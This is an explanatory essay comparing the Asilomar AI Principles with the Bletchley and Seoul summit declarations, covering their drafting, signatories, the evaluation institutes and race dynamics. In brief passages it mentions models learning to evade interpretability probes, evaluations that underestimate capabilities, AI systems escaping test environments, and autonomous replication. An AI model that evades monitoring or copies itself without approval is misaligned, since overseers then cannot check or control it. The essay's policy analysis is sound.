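# The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles compared with the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations

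## Where the texts came from and who agreed to them

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. AI researchers, company executives, economists, lawyers and philosophers agreed on them in January 2017 at a conference at Asilomar, a conference ground in Pacific Grove, California. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, organised the event. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and one of FLI's founders, introduced the list to a wider public in his popular book *Life 3.0* (2017).

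At a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed on three more texts: the Seoul Declaration, its annex (the Seoul Statement of Intent) and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Neither these texts nor the Asilomar principles are legally binding.

Governments kept an Asilomar principle if the same demand appears in a summit text, changed it if the subject appears there with a different duty, addressee or scope, and dropped it if it has no counterpart there. How much we can infer from these outcomes depends on who took part in the meetings and what was required to include a sentence in the text.

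### How FLI drafted the Asilomar principles

FLI had already held one such conference, in Puerto Rico in 2015, to get leading AI researchers working on safety. The follow-up ran from 6 to 8 January 2017, after a two-day workshop for researchers with FLI grants. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists roughly 155 attendees, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei (both then at OpenAI), Yann LeCun of Facebook, the academics Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who was also a sponsor. Governments had almost no part in it. Two speakers on the programme came from public agencies: Jason Matheny from IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, and Irakli Beridze from UNICRI, a United Nations institute for research on crime and justice.

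Drafting of the Asilomar principles began before the conference. By the end of 2016 the White House, Stanford University, the engineers' association IEEE, an industry group called the Partnership on AI and dozens of others had published views on how to handle AI. Lucas Perry of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) read every such document the team had found and extracted the opinions. According to Tegmark, the team then grouped similar opinions, cut repetition and bureaucratic wording, and added influential views voiced only in talks or in private. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who took part, told FLI that the result was "something like a meta-analysis" of existing proposals.

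A month before the conference, FLI sent this list to the participants, asked for corrections and new principles, and revised it heavily in response. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles that interested them most and came back with refinements, some new principles and, in several cases, competing versions of a single principle. FLI then surveyed all the participants on each version of each principle. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) gives the same sequence as the book and the same threshold for keeping a principle, which was support from at least 90% of participants.

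Tegmark says that some principles got over 97% support, but not which ones. One principle that failed was a "consciousness caution", which advised people to avoid strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would have or need consciousness or feelings. It went through many versions, and in the last one the drafters replaced "consciousness" with "subjective experience", but it still reached only 88%. If all of the roughly 155 people on Conn's list answered the survey, that was three or four votes short of passing, and any sixteen participants could have blocked any principle.

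Requiring 90% support favours wording that people with quite different worries can all accept. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list and agreed with principle 19, which warns against strong assumptions about upper limits on AI. But he told FLI that the principle "bothers me", because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an imminent danger, when job losses and terrorism seemed far more pressing to him. People could therefore support a principle without agreeing on why it mattered. Anthony Aguirre, another FLI founder, thought some looseness was useful at that stage. When Gizmodo asked him about the vague phrase "beneficial intelligence" in principle 1, he replied, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways."

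The finished list has three parts. Principles 1 to 5 deal with research. Principle 5, on race avoidance, says that teams developing AI should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety. Principles 6 to 18 deal with ethics and values, including privacy, courts, prosperity and weapons. Principle 10 is about alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Principles 19 to 23 deal with longer-term issues. Under principle 22, strict safety measures must apply to recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI improves AI and each improved system is better able to make the next improvement. Under principle 23, superintelligence, meaning AI whose general intelligence is far beyond the human level, should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. Most of the principles use "should", and only three use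 "must": 13 on liberty, 21 on catastrophic risk and 22 on self-improving systems.

### What the principles were for, and who signed them

Tegmark wrote the epilogue of *Life 3.0* in high spirits on the flight home from the conference. He hoped the principles would start more detailed discussions and "ultimately lead to sensible AI strategies and policies". He conceded that a few of them sound about as uncontroversial as praise of motherhood, but argued that many have real content, which readers can check by stating the opposite and asking whether anyone believes it.

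After the conference, FLI put the list online for anyone to sign. CSER (2017), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reported over 1,500 signatures by the end of that January, and according to Tegmark's book, the signatories include more than a thousand AI researchers. The web page of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) shows 5,720 signatures. An older tally on the same page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others, so specialists made up about a third at that point. These signatures are weaker evidence of agreement than the survey, because participants at Asilomar judged each principle separately, while people who signed online could only endorse the list as a whole.

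On 30 August 2018 California unanimously adopted legislation supporting the principles, as the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) records. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited principle 20, on planning for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and said that such planning was not happening.

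Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, discuss that letter as part of a broader attack on FLI's methods. They object that the conference was invitation-only and that it let the people who build and sell a technology set the terms on which everyone else would later debate it. They put attendance at over 1,000, which does not match FLI's own list of names; perhaps they counted signatories as participants. Their objection still holds, because the guest list was mostly researchers and companies, and the public had no say in the wording. But it distinguishes Asilomar less well from the summits, where governments also met by invitation, with companies in some of the sessions, and the public had no vote on the wording. Unlike the Asilomar principles, the summit declarations had the agreement of states, many of which answer to voters.

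### How governments agreed on the summit texts

| Summit text | Date | Who agreed to it | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 | Agreed |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, at leaders' level | Not invited to the session |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | Not invited to the session |
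| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, at ministers' level | Attended, did not sign |

The UK convened the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the attending countries agreed to the declaration on 1 November, the first of the two days. James and Suleiman (2023) reported for Reuters, in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*, that Britain published the text that day. Officials must therefore have settled nearly all of the wording before the delegations met, whereas participants at Asilomar could still rewrite the list during the meeting.

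It is harder to establish who drafted the summit texts. Digital Watch, in *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety*, credits the UK government with introducing the declaration, and a host commonly prepares the first draft of such a document. But none of the four texts names its drafters, and the press releases from Seoul describe what governments agreed, not how they settled on the wording. FLI published the steps it followed, its threshold and the score of a principle that failed. Outsiders have no comparable figure for any sentence cut from the Bletchley Declaration during negotiation, so they cannot tell whether one government objected or twenty. Governments also endorsed each text as a whole, not clause by clause.

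The Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has a narrower subject than the Asilomar list in one respect. It opens with AI in general, including its use in housing, jobs, health and justice, but its agenda for action is about frontier AI. The term covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some specialised systems that could cause harm. The agenda is to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to build safety policies in each country, which may differ between countries.

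Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit, and on 21 May 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a session of leaders by video link. The leaders agreed to the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which gives safety, innovation and inclusivity equal standing as goals. The signatories were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the EU. The same group agreed to the annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The UK government published both texts. The annex is mostly about AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks; some have since changed their names.

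The same ten countries and the EU had already met as a smaller group on the second day at Bletchley. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the companies that met with them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The leaders of those four companies, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk, had all been at Asilomar. So although researchers signed the principles and governments signed the declarations, some of the same people were connected to both.

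The ministers met in person on 22 May, with Lee Jong-Ho of South Korea and Michelle Donelan of the UK chairing. Their text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), is the longest and most specific of the three from Seoul. Its ideas include severe-risk thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk beyond which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards, and autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself and keeps the copies running without human approval. The companies also made promises in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but those are not a government text.

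Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministers' statement, which had Mexico and New Zealand as new signatories. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration five months after Seoul. In the New Zealand government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, the science minister, Judith Collins, presented this as following on from the Seoul signature.

### China at Bletchley and Seoul

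The most striking signatory of the Bletchley Declaration was China, which signed alongside the United States. Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, welcomed China's attendance but also said that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries (quoted in Fortune, 2023). China was not in the smaller group that met on the second day.

China is absent from all the Seoul texts, but it could have chosen to join only the one from the ministerial meeting. According to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington research institute, the hosts invited China only to that meeting, as at Bletchley. China was not in the session that agreed the Seoul Declaration and the Statement of Intent, so its absence from those two texts is not evidence of its views.

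China did not sign the Ministerial Statement, although it took part in the Seoul meetings. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that Chinese representatives attended in person and joined the day's discussions on safety, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024) lists China among the main participants in the ministers' sessions. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) noted the same day that China was not part of the agreements. The UK release gives no reason and expresses only a hope for "continued engagement". China may have objected to the substance, to the other signatories or to having had little part in drafting the text. Different sets of states agreed to the Ministerial Statement and the Bletchley Declaration, which matters when the Statement includes something that Bletchley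 does not.

Fortune, citing the Financial Times, reported that several Chinese academics at the Bletchley summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than the declaration contained, because of AI's "existential risk to humanity". This is a small piece of evidence that governments and researchers at the same summit held different views.

### What the signatures commit anyone to

The Asilomar principles are not binding. Gizmodo pointed out at the time that the list had no provision for enforcement or updates, and that a developer could break every principle without consequence. Grebey's *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I.* quotes a passage in which FLI itself called the collection "by no means comprehensive" and open to differing interpretations.

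Governments issued the summit declarations, but the texts have no treaty provisions for ratification, entry into force or handling breaches. The Bletchley Declaration also has no signature clause. It ends with a list under the words "The countries represented were", so "signatory" is a loose term for a government that allowed its name to be listed. The declarations use verbs of intention, such as "affirm", "recognise", "resolve" and "encourage", often accompanied by "as appropriate".

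Official summaries tend to make this language stronger. The Statement of Intent contains a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety. The UK government wrote in a press release the same day, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, that the agreement "has committed nations to work together" to launch one. A comparison with the Asilomar principles therefore has to rely on the wording of the texts themselves. Where the Ministerial Statement refers to binding law, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, it cites duties that states already had and adds none.

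Texts of this sort can still have effects. In 2017 Lin gave Gizmodo the example of the Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which the United States had not signed but, in Lin's view, followed anyway because breaking so strong a norm would be politically damaging. A closer precedent comes from Asilomar itself. In 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met there to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, and recommended ways to contain the new organisms. As Blue and Hogan recount, the US National Institutes of Health turned those recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded within about a year, which gave scientists who wanted federal money a strong reason to comply.

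## All 23 principles checked against the summit texts

The table below lists each Asilomar principle with the closest wording from any of the four summit texts and a verdict of kept, changed or dropped. The verdicts are editorial judgments that neither FLI nor any government has endorsed. A verdict is marked "arguable" if a careful reader could reach a different one.

### How to read the wording

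Tegmark's negation test, which checks whether anyone believes the opposite of a sentence, helps sort the wording of both the principles and the summit declarations. *Life 3.0* gives two examples. Someone who declares superintelligence impossible contradicts principle 19, which warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Someone who calls research on reducing existential risk from AI a total waste contradicts principle 21, which requires planning and mitigation for such risks. Some people held these views in 2017, so both principles pass.

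The second example is less convincing than the first. Principle 21 requires efforts "commensurate with their expected impact", so someone who thinks that impact is close to zero could sign it and make no effort. The test also shows only whether a sentence rules out an opinion. Principle 19 rules out an opinion, but someone who agrees with it doesn't have to do anything differently.

Much of the summit language on safety fails the test because nobody argues for the opposite. At Bletchley, for example, governments affirmed that people should design and use AI "in a manner that is safe". But they also gave frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which passes because some people would put the main responsibility on whoever uses the systems.

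A declaration can mention a subject without committing anyone to act on it. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "welcome" the recognition that ten subjects, from human rights to privacy and data protection, need attention, and affirm that addressing them is urgent. But they set no deadline and name no responsible body for any of the ten, so a government could endorse the passage without changing its privacy law.

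A missing word also does not show that governments rejected an idea, since they discuss AI in many other places. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints all three Seoul texts. In the declaration, leaders cite the OECD's AI principles, a code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process and a UN General Assembly resolution. Negotiators may have left a subject out because one of those documents already covered it. A single legislature has fewer parties to satisfy than a summit does. California lawmakers reprinted all 23 principles word for word in a resolution, the State of California's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), and supported them as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy.

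The source of each phrase matters too, because China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and to none of the Seoul texts.

### The 23 principles side by side

| No. | Asilomar principle, in brief | Nearest summit wording | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research should aim at "beneficial intelligence" | "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" | Bletchley Declaration | Changed |
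| 2 | Investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use | "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" | Bletchley Declaration | Changed |
| 3 | Healthy exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers | "the best science available for policy making" | Bletchley Declaration | Kept |
| 4 | Cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers and developers | "openness, transparency, and reciprocity" | Statement of Intent | Changed |
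| 5 | Race avoidance | None | – | Dropped |
| 6 | Systems safe and secure for their whole operational lifetime | "safety must be considered across the AI lifecycle" | Bletchley Declaration | Kept (arguable) |
| 7 | Possible to find out why a system caused harm | "transparency, interpretability and explainability" | Ministerial Statement | Changed |
| 8 | Auditable explanations when AI takes part in judicial decisions | "transparency and explainability" | Bletchley Declaration | Changed (arguable) |
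| 9 | Builders share responsibility for the moral implications of AI | "a particularly strong responsibility" | Bletchley Declaration | Kept (arguable) |
| 10 | Goals and behaviour aligned with human values | "alignment with human intent" | Bletchley Declaration | Changed |
| 11 | Respect for dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity | "human rights, fundamental freedoms" | Seoul Declaration | Kept |
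| 12 | A right to access, manage and control one's own data | "privacy and data protection" | Bletchley Declaration | Changed |
| 13 | No unreasonable loss of liberty when AI processes personal data | "fundamental freedoms and privacy" | Seoul Declaration | Changed |
| 14 | Benefits for as many people as possible | "benefits of AI should be shared equitably" | Ministerial Statement | Kept |
| 15 | Economic prosperity shared broadly | "inclusive economic growth" | Bletchley Declaration | Changed |
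| 16 | Humans choose whether to delegate decisions | "meaningful human oversight" | Ministerial Statement | Changed |
| 17 | Power over advanced AI should improve civic processes | "democratic values, the rule of law" | Seoul Declaration | Changed |
| 18 | No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | None | – | Dropped |
| 19 | No strong assumptions about upper limits on AI | "hard to predict" | Bletchley Declaration | Changed |
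| 20 | Care and resources to match a profound change | "a unique moment to act" | Bletchley Declaration | Changed |
| 21 | Planning and mitigation for catastrophic or existential risks | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Bletchley Declaration | Changed |
| 22 | Strict controls on self-improving or self-replicating AI | "autonomous replication and adaptation" | Ministerial Statement | Changed |
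| 23 | Superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity | "for the good of all", about AI in general | Bletchley Declaration | Dropped (arguable) |

Governments kept five principles, changed fifteen and dropped three. The verdict on principle 23 is arguable because no summit text mentions superintelligence, but a generous reader could take "for the good of all" to cover it.

Four of the five kept principles fail the negation test, because hardly anyone thinks that researchers and officials should avoid each other, that AI should be dangerous or violate human rights, or that it should benefit as few people as possible. The fifth, principle 9 on developers' responsibility, does have opponents. Each of the three dropped principles rules out something that some companies or governments want to do.

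### Research goals, funding and scientific advice

Under principle 1, AI researchers should aim to create beneficial intelligence rather than "undirected intelligence". At Bletchley, governments wrote about how people build and use AI, and assumed that research would continue. In Seoul, ministers went further and said they were "committed to supporting and promoting advancements in AI technologies", giving climate change, health and food security as reasons. A laboratory that built ever more capable systems with no particular use in mind, but tested each one carefully, would satisfy most of what governments wrote and still fall short of principle 1.

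Tegmark recalls that before FLI's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, government agencies had given essentially no funding to AI safety research. Elon Musk then donated $10 million, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a Californian charity, added to it. About 300 teams applied for a total of about $100 million, and FLI funded 37 of them. Musk had hesitated at first because he worried that a safety research programme might give false reassurance while reckless developers carried on.

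Under principle 2, investment in AI should be accompanied by funding for research on its beneficial use, including questions in computer science, economics, law and ethics, such as what legal and ethical status AI should have. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments resolved to support research on frontier AI safety and to develop "relevant public sector capability". This research commitment is limited to safety and is not tied to investment. Principle 2 gives no ratio, but it implies that research funding should rise with spending on AI. A government can meet the Bletchley commitment with a fixed budget even if private investment multiplies.

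Governments kept principle 3, on exchange between researchers and policy-makers, almost intact. In the Statement of Intent, leaders acknowledged the need for a "reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible body of evidence" to inform policy. Most of the summit wording covers only one side of the exchange, in which scientists give evidence to officials, but the ministers in Seoul also wanted "constructive dialogue with developers", which is close enough to count as a match.

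This principle also led to a lasting publication, the International AI Safety Report. The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, a ministerial statement of 9 November 2023, describes how it began. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers at Asilomar, to chair a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Leading academics would support him, and a panel from the participating countries would advise. All the countries at Bletchley, including China, welcomed the plan.

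An interim edition was ready for Seoul, where ministers resolved to work together on future reports. Leaders also said they intended to use such assessments "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". Each government decides what is "appropriate", so it remains free to ignore them. Bengio and his colleagues published the first full edition in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and a second in February 2026, before the one in India. Principle 3 is a general call for conversation, while the governments set up a recurring report with a chair and an advisory panel.

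### The safety institutes and their network

The AI safety institute is the other institution to grow out of principles 2 and 3. Britain launched the first one at the time of the Bletchley summit. According to the same UK Parliament statement, participating countries agreed to develop state-led evaluation and safety research, "depending on their circumstances". Companies agreed to support independent testing of the next versions of their models. Governments would therefore do some of the research with their own staff and would not have to rely on grants or on what companies chose to publish.

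In the Statement of Intent, leaders listed steps the institutes could take together, such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring harms and safety incidents, exchanging tests and datasets, and creating shared technical resources. The steps were optional, since the list begins with "These steps may include", but the institutes acted on it within six months.

On 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from ten members met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In its mission statement (2024), the network presented itself as "affirming and building on" the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy had agreed to that statement but were not members of the network, while Kenya joined without having agreed to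 it. China had not agreed to the statement and was not a member.

The network and its British and American members have since dropped "safety" from their names, while the Canadian and Singaporean institutes have kept it. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That December, the network met in San Diego and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to "long-term priorities" and the pace of AI development. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a new focus on the science behind testing.

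The American institute has changed its name more than once. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). President Trump had told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because he thought AI had a branding problem, Morales (2026) reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The new name therefore does not mean that the US government has taken up principle 23.

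A new name need not mean new work, so the network's output is better evidence of its direction. It still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the contents. The guidance is for independent evaluators, and it covers:

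- how to define the purpose of an evaluation and choose suitable benchmarks
- how to make results from different evaluators comparable
- how to draw out the best performance that a model is capable of, so that a test does not underestimate it
- how to keep logs and find errors in the testing process

This is more concrete than anything in the Statement of Intent, but narrower. It gives evaluators guidance but does not cover what a developer should do after a bad result. The network plans to turn next to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

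*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and adds that several other national institutes use its testing software, Inspect. But the British institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, and giving it that power would take legislation.

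In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Britain got its access back after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who argue for a wider role for the institute, rely on press reports for this episode. But the institute's dependence on goodwill is not in dispute. In October 2026 the institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and hoped instead to contribute to shared technical standards.

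The American body's position is also unsettled. Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported in October 2026 that the administration planned to move three of the body's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

The 17-day interruption is also relevant to principle 4, which calls for a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers and developers. In Seoul, leaders used similar words, "openness, transparency, and reciprocity", but applied them to relations between governments. The principle was about rival laboratories, and no summit text calls for them to trust one another or share their work. Even the commitment between governments is limited, because the Statement of Intent lists "appropriate research security practices" among the possible steps, and research security usually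 means restricting access. When the White House put American reviews first, it showed how security can override reciprocity between two allies.

### Safe systems and explanations of harm

Principle 6 requires AI systems to be safe and secure for as long as they operate, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". The phrase in the table, that safety "must be considered" across the lifecycle, is weaker, since a company can consider safety and then release a dangerous product. But the Bletchley Declaration also opens by affirming that people should design, develop, deploy and use AI safely, which is the same demand as principle 6, so the verdict is "kept".

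Governments also widened the period that the principle covers. A system's operational lifetime starts when someone puts it to use, while the AI lifecycle includes its design and training. This difference has become more important. In its October 2026 paper, the AI Security Institute warned that risks were now emerging earlier, during development, and that progress had outpaced several practices for managing them. The summit wording would cover an AI system that breaks out of a test environment before its release, but a strict reading of principle 6 would not.

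The word "verifiably" in Principle 6 is harder to satisfy. The closest summit language is the call for "systems for safety testing" and evaluations, which assumes that the tests work. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, held a workshop in Seoul on 6 July 2026 for nearly 200 people from companies, universities, governments and safety organisations. Its summary, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), lists several weaknesses in current methods. Evaluators often test models with a fraction of the computing power the models have in real use, which can hide their capabilities. Models have overtaken the human experts who grade some benchmarks. They can also learn to evade probes, which are tools for detecting signs of a particular property inside a model. Principle 6 allows for such problems by asking for verification only "where applicable and feasible". Governments did not qualify their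 call for testing in this way, though they also promised less.

Under principle 7, if an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why. The Ministerial Statement lists transparency, interpretability and explainability among the principles of AI safety. Interpretability, which means understanding how a model works internally, would help investigators explain a failure. But the statement does not connect it with investigations or give anyone a duty to explain a particular harm. The Statement of Intent mentions monitoring harms and incidents, which would show that something went wrong but not necessarily why.

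Most of the transparency in the summit texts comes before any harm, whereas principle 7 applies afterwards. At Bletchley, governments encouraged developers to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". A regulator with a company's plan can object before anyone gets hurt. A person whom the system later harms gets less than principle 7 would provide, since the plan may not explain what happened. The summit texts replace one duty with another, so the verdict is "changed".

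Some people already thought in 2017 that the Asilomar wording on transparency was too weak. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had attended the Puerto Rico conference but was not invited to Asilomar. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) called principles 7 and 8 "much too narrow" and refused to sign the list. He argued that many actions of advanced AI would be too subtle for people to notice, so they might never know there was a harm to investigate. He wanted everyone to know the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems.

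Hibbard answered the objection that openness would help malicious developers by saying that respectable companies hide misconduct too, and pointed to Volkswagen, which had used secret software to cheat on emissions tests. He thought algorithms alone would not help malicious developers much, because they would still need large amounts of data and computing power, which governments could detect.

Governments did not adopt Hibbard's proposal either. They encouraged "context-appropriate" transparency, which lets companies and officials decide how much to publish. There are now better reasons for some secrecy than Hibbard allowed for. In a paper summarised by the AI Security Institute, Canada's safety institute argues for maximum transparency about the aims and methods of evaluations. But it would withhold test data on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards and details of successful attacks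 on a model's safeguards, because publishing them could help people misuse AI.

Under principle 8, an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should provide a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority can audit. The Bletchley Declaration names justice as one of the areas where AI is already used, acknowledges risks in those areas, and lists explainability and human oversight among ten subjects that need attention. Together, these passages could be read as a weak version of principle 8. But the declaration doesn't mention judges or defendants, so a stricter reader would mark the principle as dropped.

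### What developers are responsible for

Principle 9 calls the designers and builders of advanced AI "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use and misuse, with "a responsibility and opportunity to shape those implications". This wording is gentle, because a stakeholder has an interest in the outcome and an opportunity can be declined.

The Bletchley Declaration is firmer. It says that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, and it names safety testing and evaluations as ways to meet it. This makes it easier to tell whether a company is failing, because people can check whether it released a model without testing but may argue at length over whether it neglected the moral implications of AI.

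The wording is also narrower because it covers safety rather than all moral implications. Those implications include job losses, manipulation and the concentration of power, and a company could build a thoroughly safe system that contributed to all of them. Anyone who thinks this narrowing matters more than the firmer duty would classify principle 9 as changed.

The emphasis shifted again in Seoul, where leaders recognised "the particular responsibility of organizations developing and deploying frontier AI", adding deployers but leaving out the word "strong". In the same sentence they noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the first time this responsibility appeared alongside specific company promises. In the Ministerial Statement, ministers also recognised governments' role in setting up frameworks to manage risks, and their "increasing role" in promoting outside evaluations of models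 that could pose severe risks. Principle 9 does not specify who should check that builders meet their responsibility.

Before the Bletchley declaration was issued, Britain published an overview of good safety practices and, according to the UK Parliament statement, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI responded by publishing their own safety policies. This suggests that a government can influence companies without passing a law, at least when a summit is approaching and they want to attend. The British institute has no legal power, so much still depends on the companies' cooperation. In the summit texts, governments gave developers a stronger responsibility but set no penalty for neglecting it.

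### Human values and personal data

Principle 11 asks that AI be compatible with "ideals of human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity". Governments repeated nearly all of this. Human rights and fundamental freedoms appear in the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Declaration and the Ministerial Statement. Cultural diversity appears only in Seoul, where leaders wanted policies that promote "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity". None of the four texts contains the word "dignity", but it is hard to conclude much from that, because the rights that governments did mention are usually based on dignity.

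Hibbard had a more serious objection to principles 10 and 11. He wrote that people disagree about values and have conflicting interests, and that the list does not explain how to balance them. Governments could partly answer this because human rights already have treaties and courts behind them. The ministers in Seoul affirmed the importance of acting consistently with international human rights law, "in accordance with each state's obligations". This gives "human values" a more definite meaning than FLI could, but only for values that states have already put into law, and only as far as each state has accepted them.

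Cultural diversity has led to some practical work. In the Ministerial Statement, governments recognised the need for testing methods that take account of cultural and linguistic differences. The network of institutes then jointly tested how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may agree to it in a language its developers tested less. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), which lists every member of the network except the United States as a participant.

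Personal privacy fared worse. Under principle 12, people "should have the right to access, manage and control the data they generate". Guruduth Banavar of IBM told the Future of Life Institute in 2017 that he thought this crucial because AI can use a person's data to build a picture of their personality and emotional make-up, and he wanted to control how that happened to him. The principle gives individuals a right they could in theory use against a company or a state.

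The nearest wording in the Bletchley Declaration is "privacy and data protection", the last item in its list of ten subjects that need attention. The Seoul Ministerial Statement mentions "effective data management and protection", and its section on innovation includes personal data, along with copyright, among the things legal frameworks should cover. Data protection is a duty of the organisations that hold the data. A company can store information securely and process it lawfully while giving the people concerned very little say, so a mention of data protection is much weaker than a right of control.

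Some signatories' own laws already went further. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people rights to see, correct and in some cases delete the data that organisations hold about them. The United States has no general federal law of this kind. A declaration that both could accept was unlikely to include a right to control personal data, so we can infer little from its absence about what the EU wanted.

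Principle 12 would have left a gap in any case. Hibbard pointed out that it covers access, management and control but not how others use the data. He argued that people will hand over a great deal of information in return for useful services, and that companies can use that information to manipulate them. To prevent this, people would have to know the purpose of the AI systems that process their data.

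## Race avoidance: the principle the governments left out

Principle 5 is the only Asilomar principle about rivalry between AI developers, and governments left it out of the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Its full text is "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards."

Safety work takes time because a team has to test a model, investigate odd results and sometimes retrain it. A competitor that skips these steps can release its own model first and keep most of the rewards of being first, such as customers, investment and prestige. If its system then causes a disaster, many people who had no say in the decision will suffer too. Each team can therefore have a reason to cut corners even when all of them would prefer that nobody did.

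### When cutting corners pays

FLI later funded research on this problem. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. In its model, two teams compete over a series of rounds for a large prize, such as dominance of a market. In each round, a team either does its safety work, which takes time and money, or skips it and moves faster. A team that always skips it risks a disaster that wipes out everything it has won, and a team that skips it half the time runs half that risk.

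Their main example has a prize of 10,000 points. A careful team needs 100 rounds to reach it, so the prize is worth 100 points per round of work. A team that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast and finishes in about 67 rounds, which makes the same prize worth 150 points per round. Teams that finish together split the prize. They also earn a few points per round from selling products along the way, but these are too small to matter here. Suppose that always skipping safety work brings a 50% risk of disaster. A team's average points per round are then:

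| | Rival does its safety work | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Team does its safety work | 50 | 0 |
| Team skips it | 75 | 37.5 |

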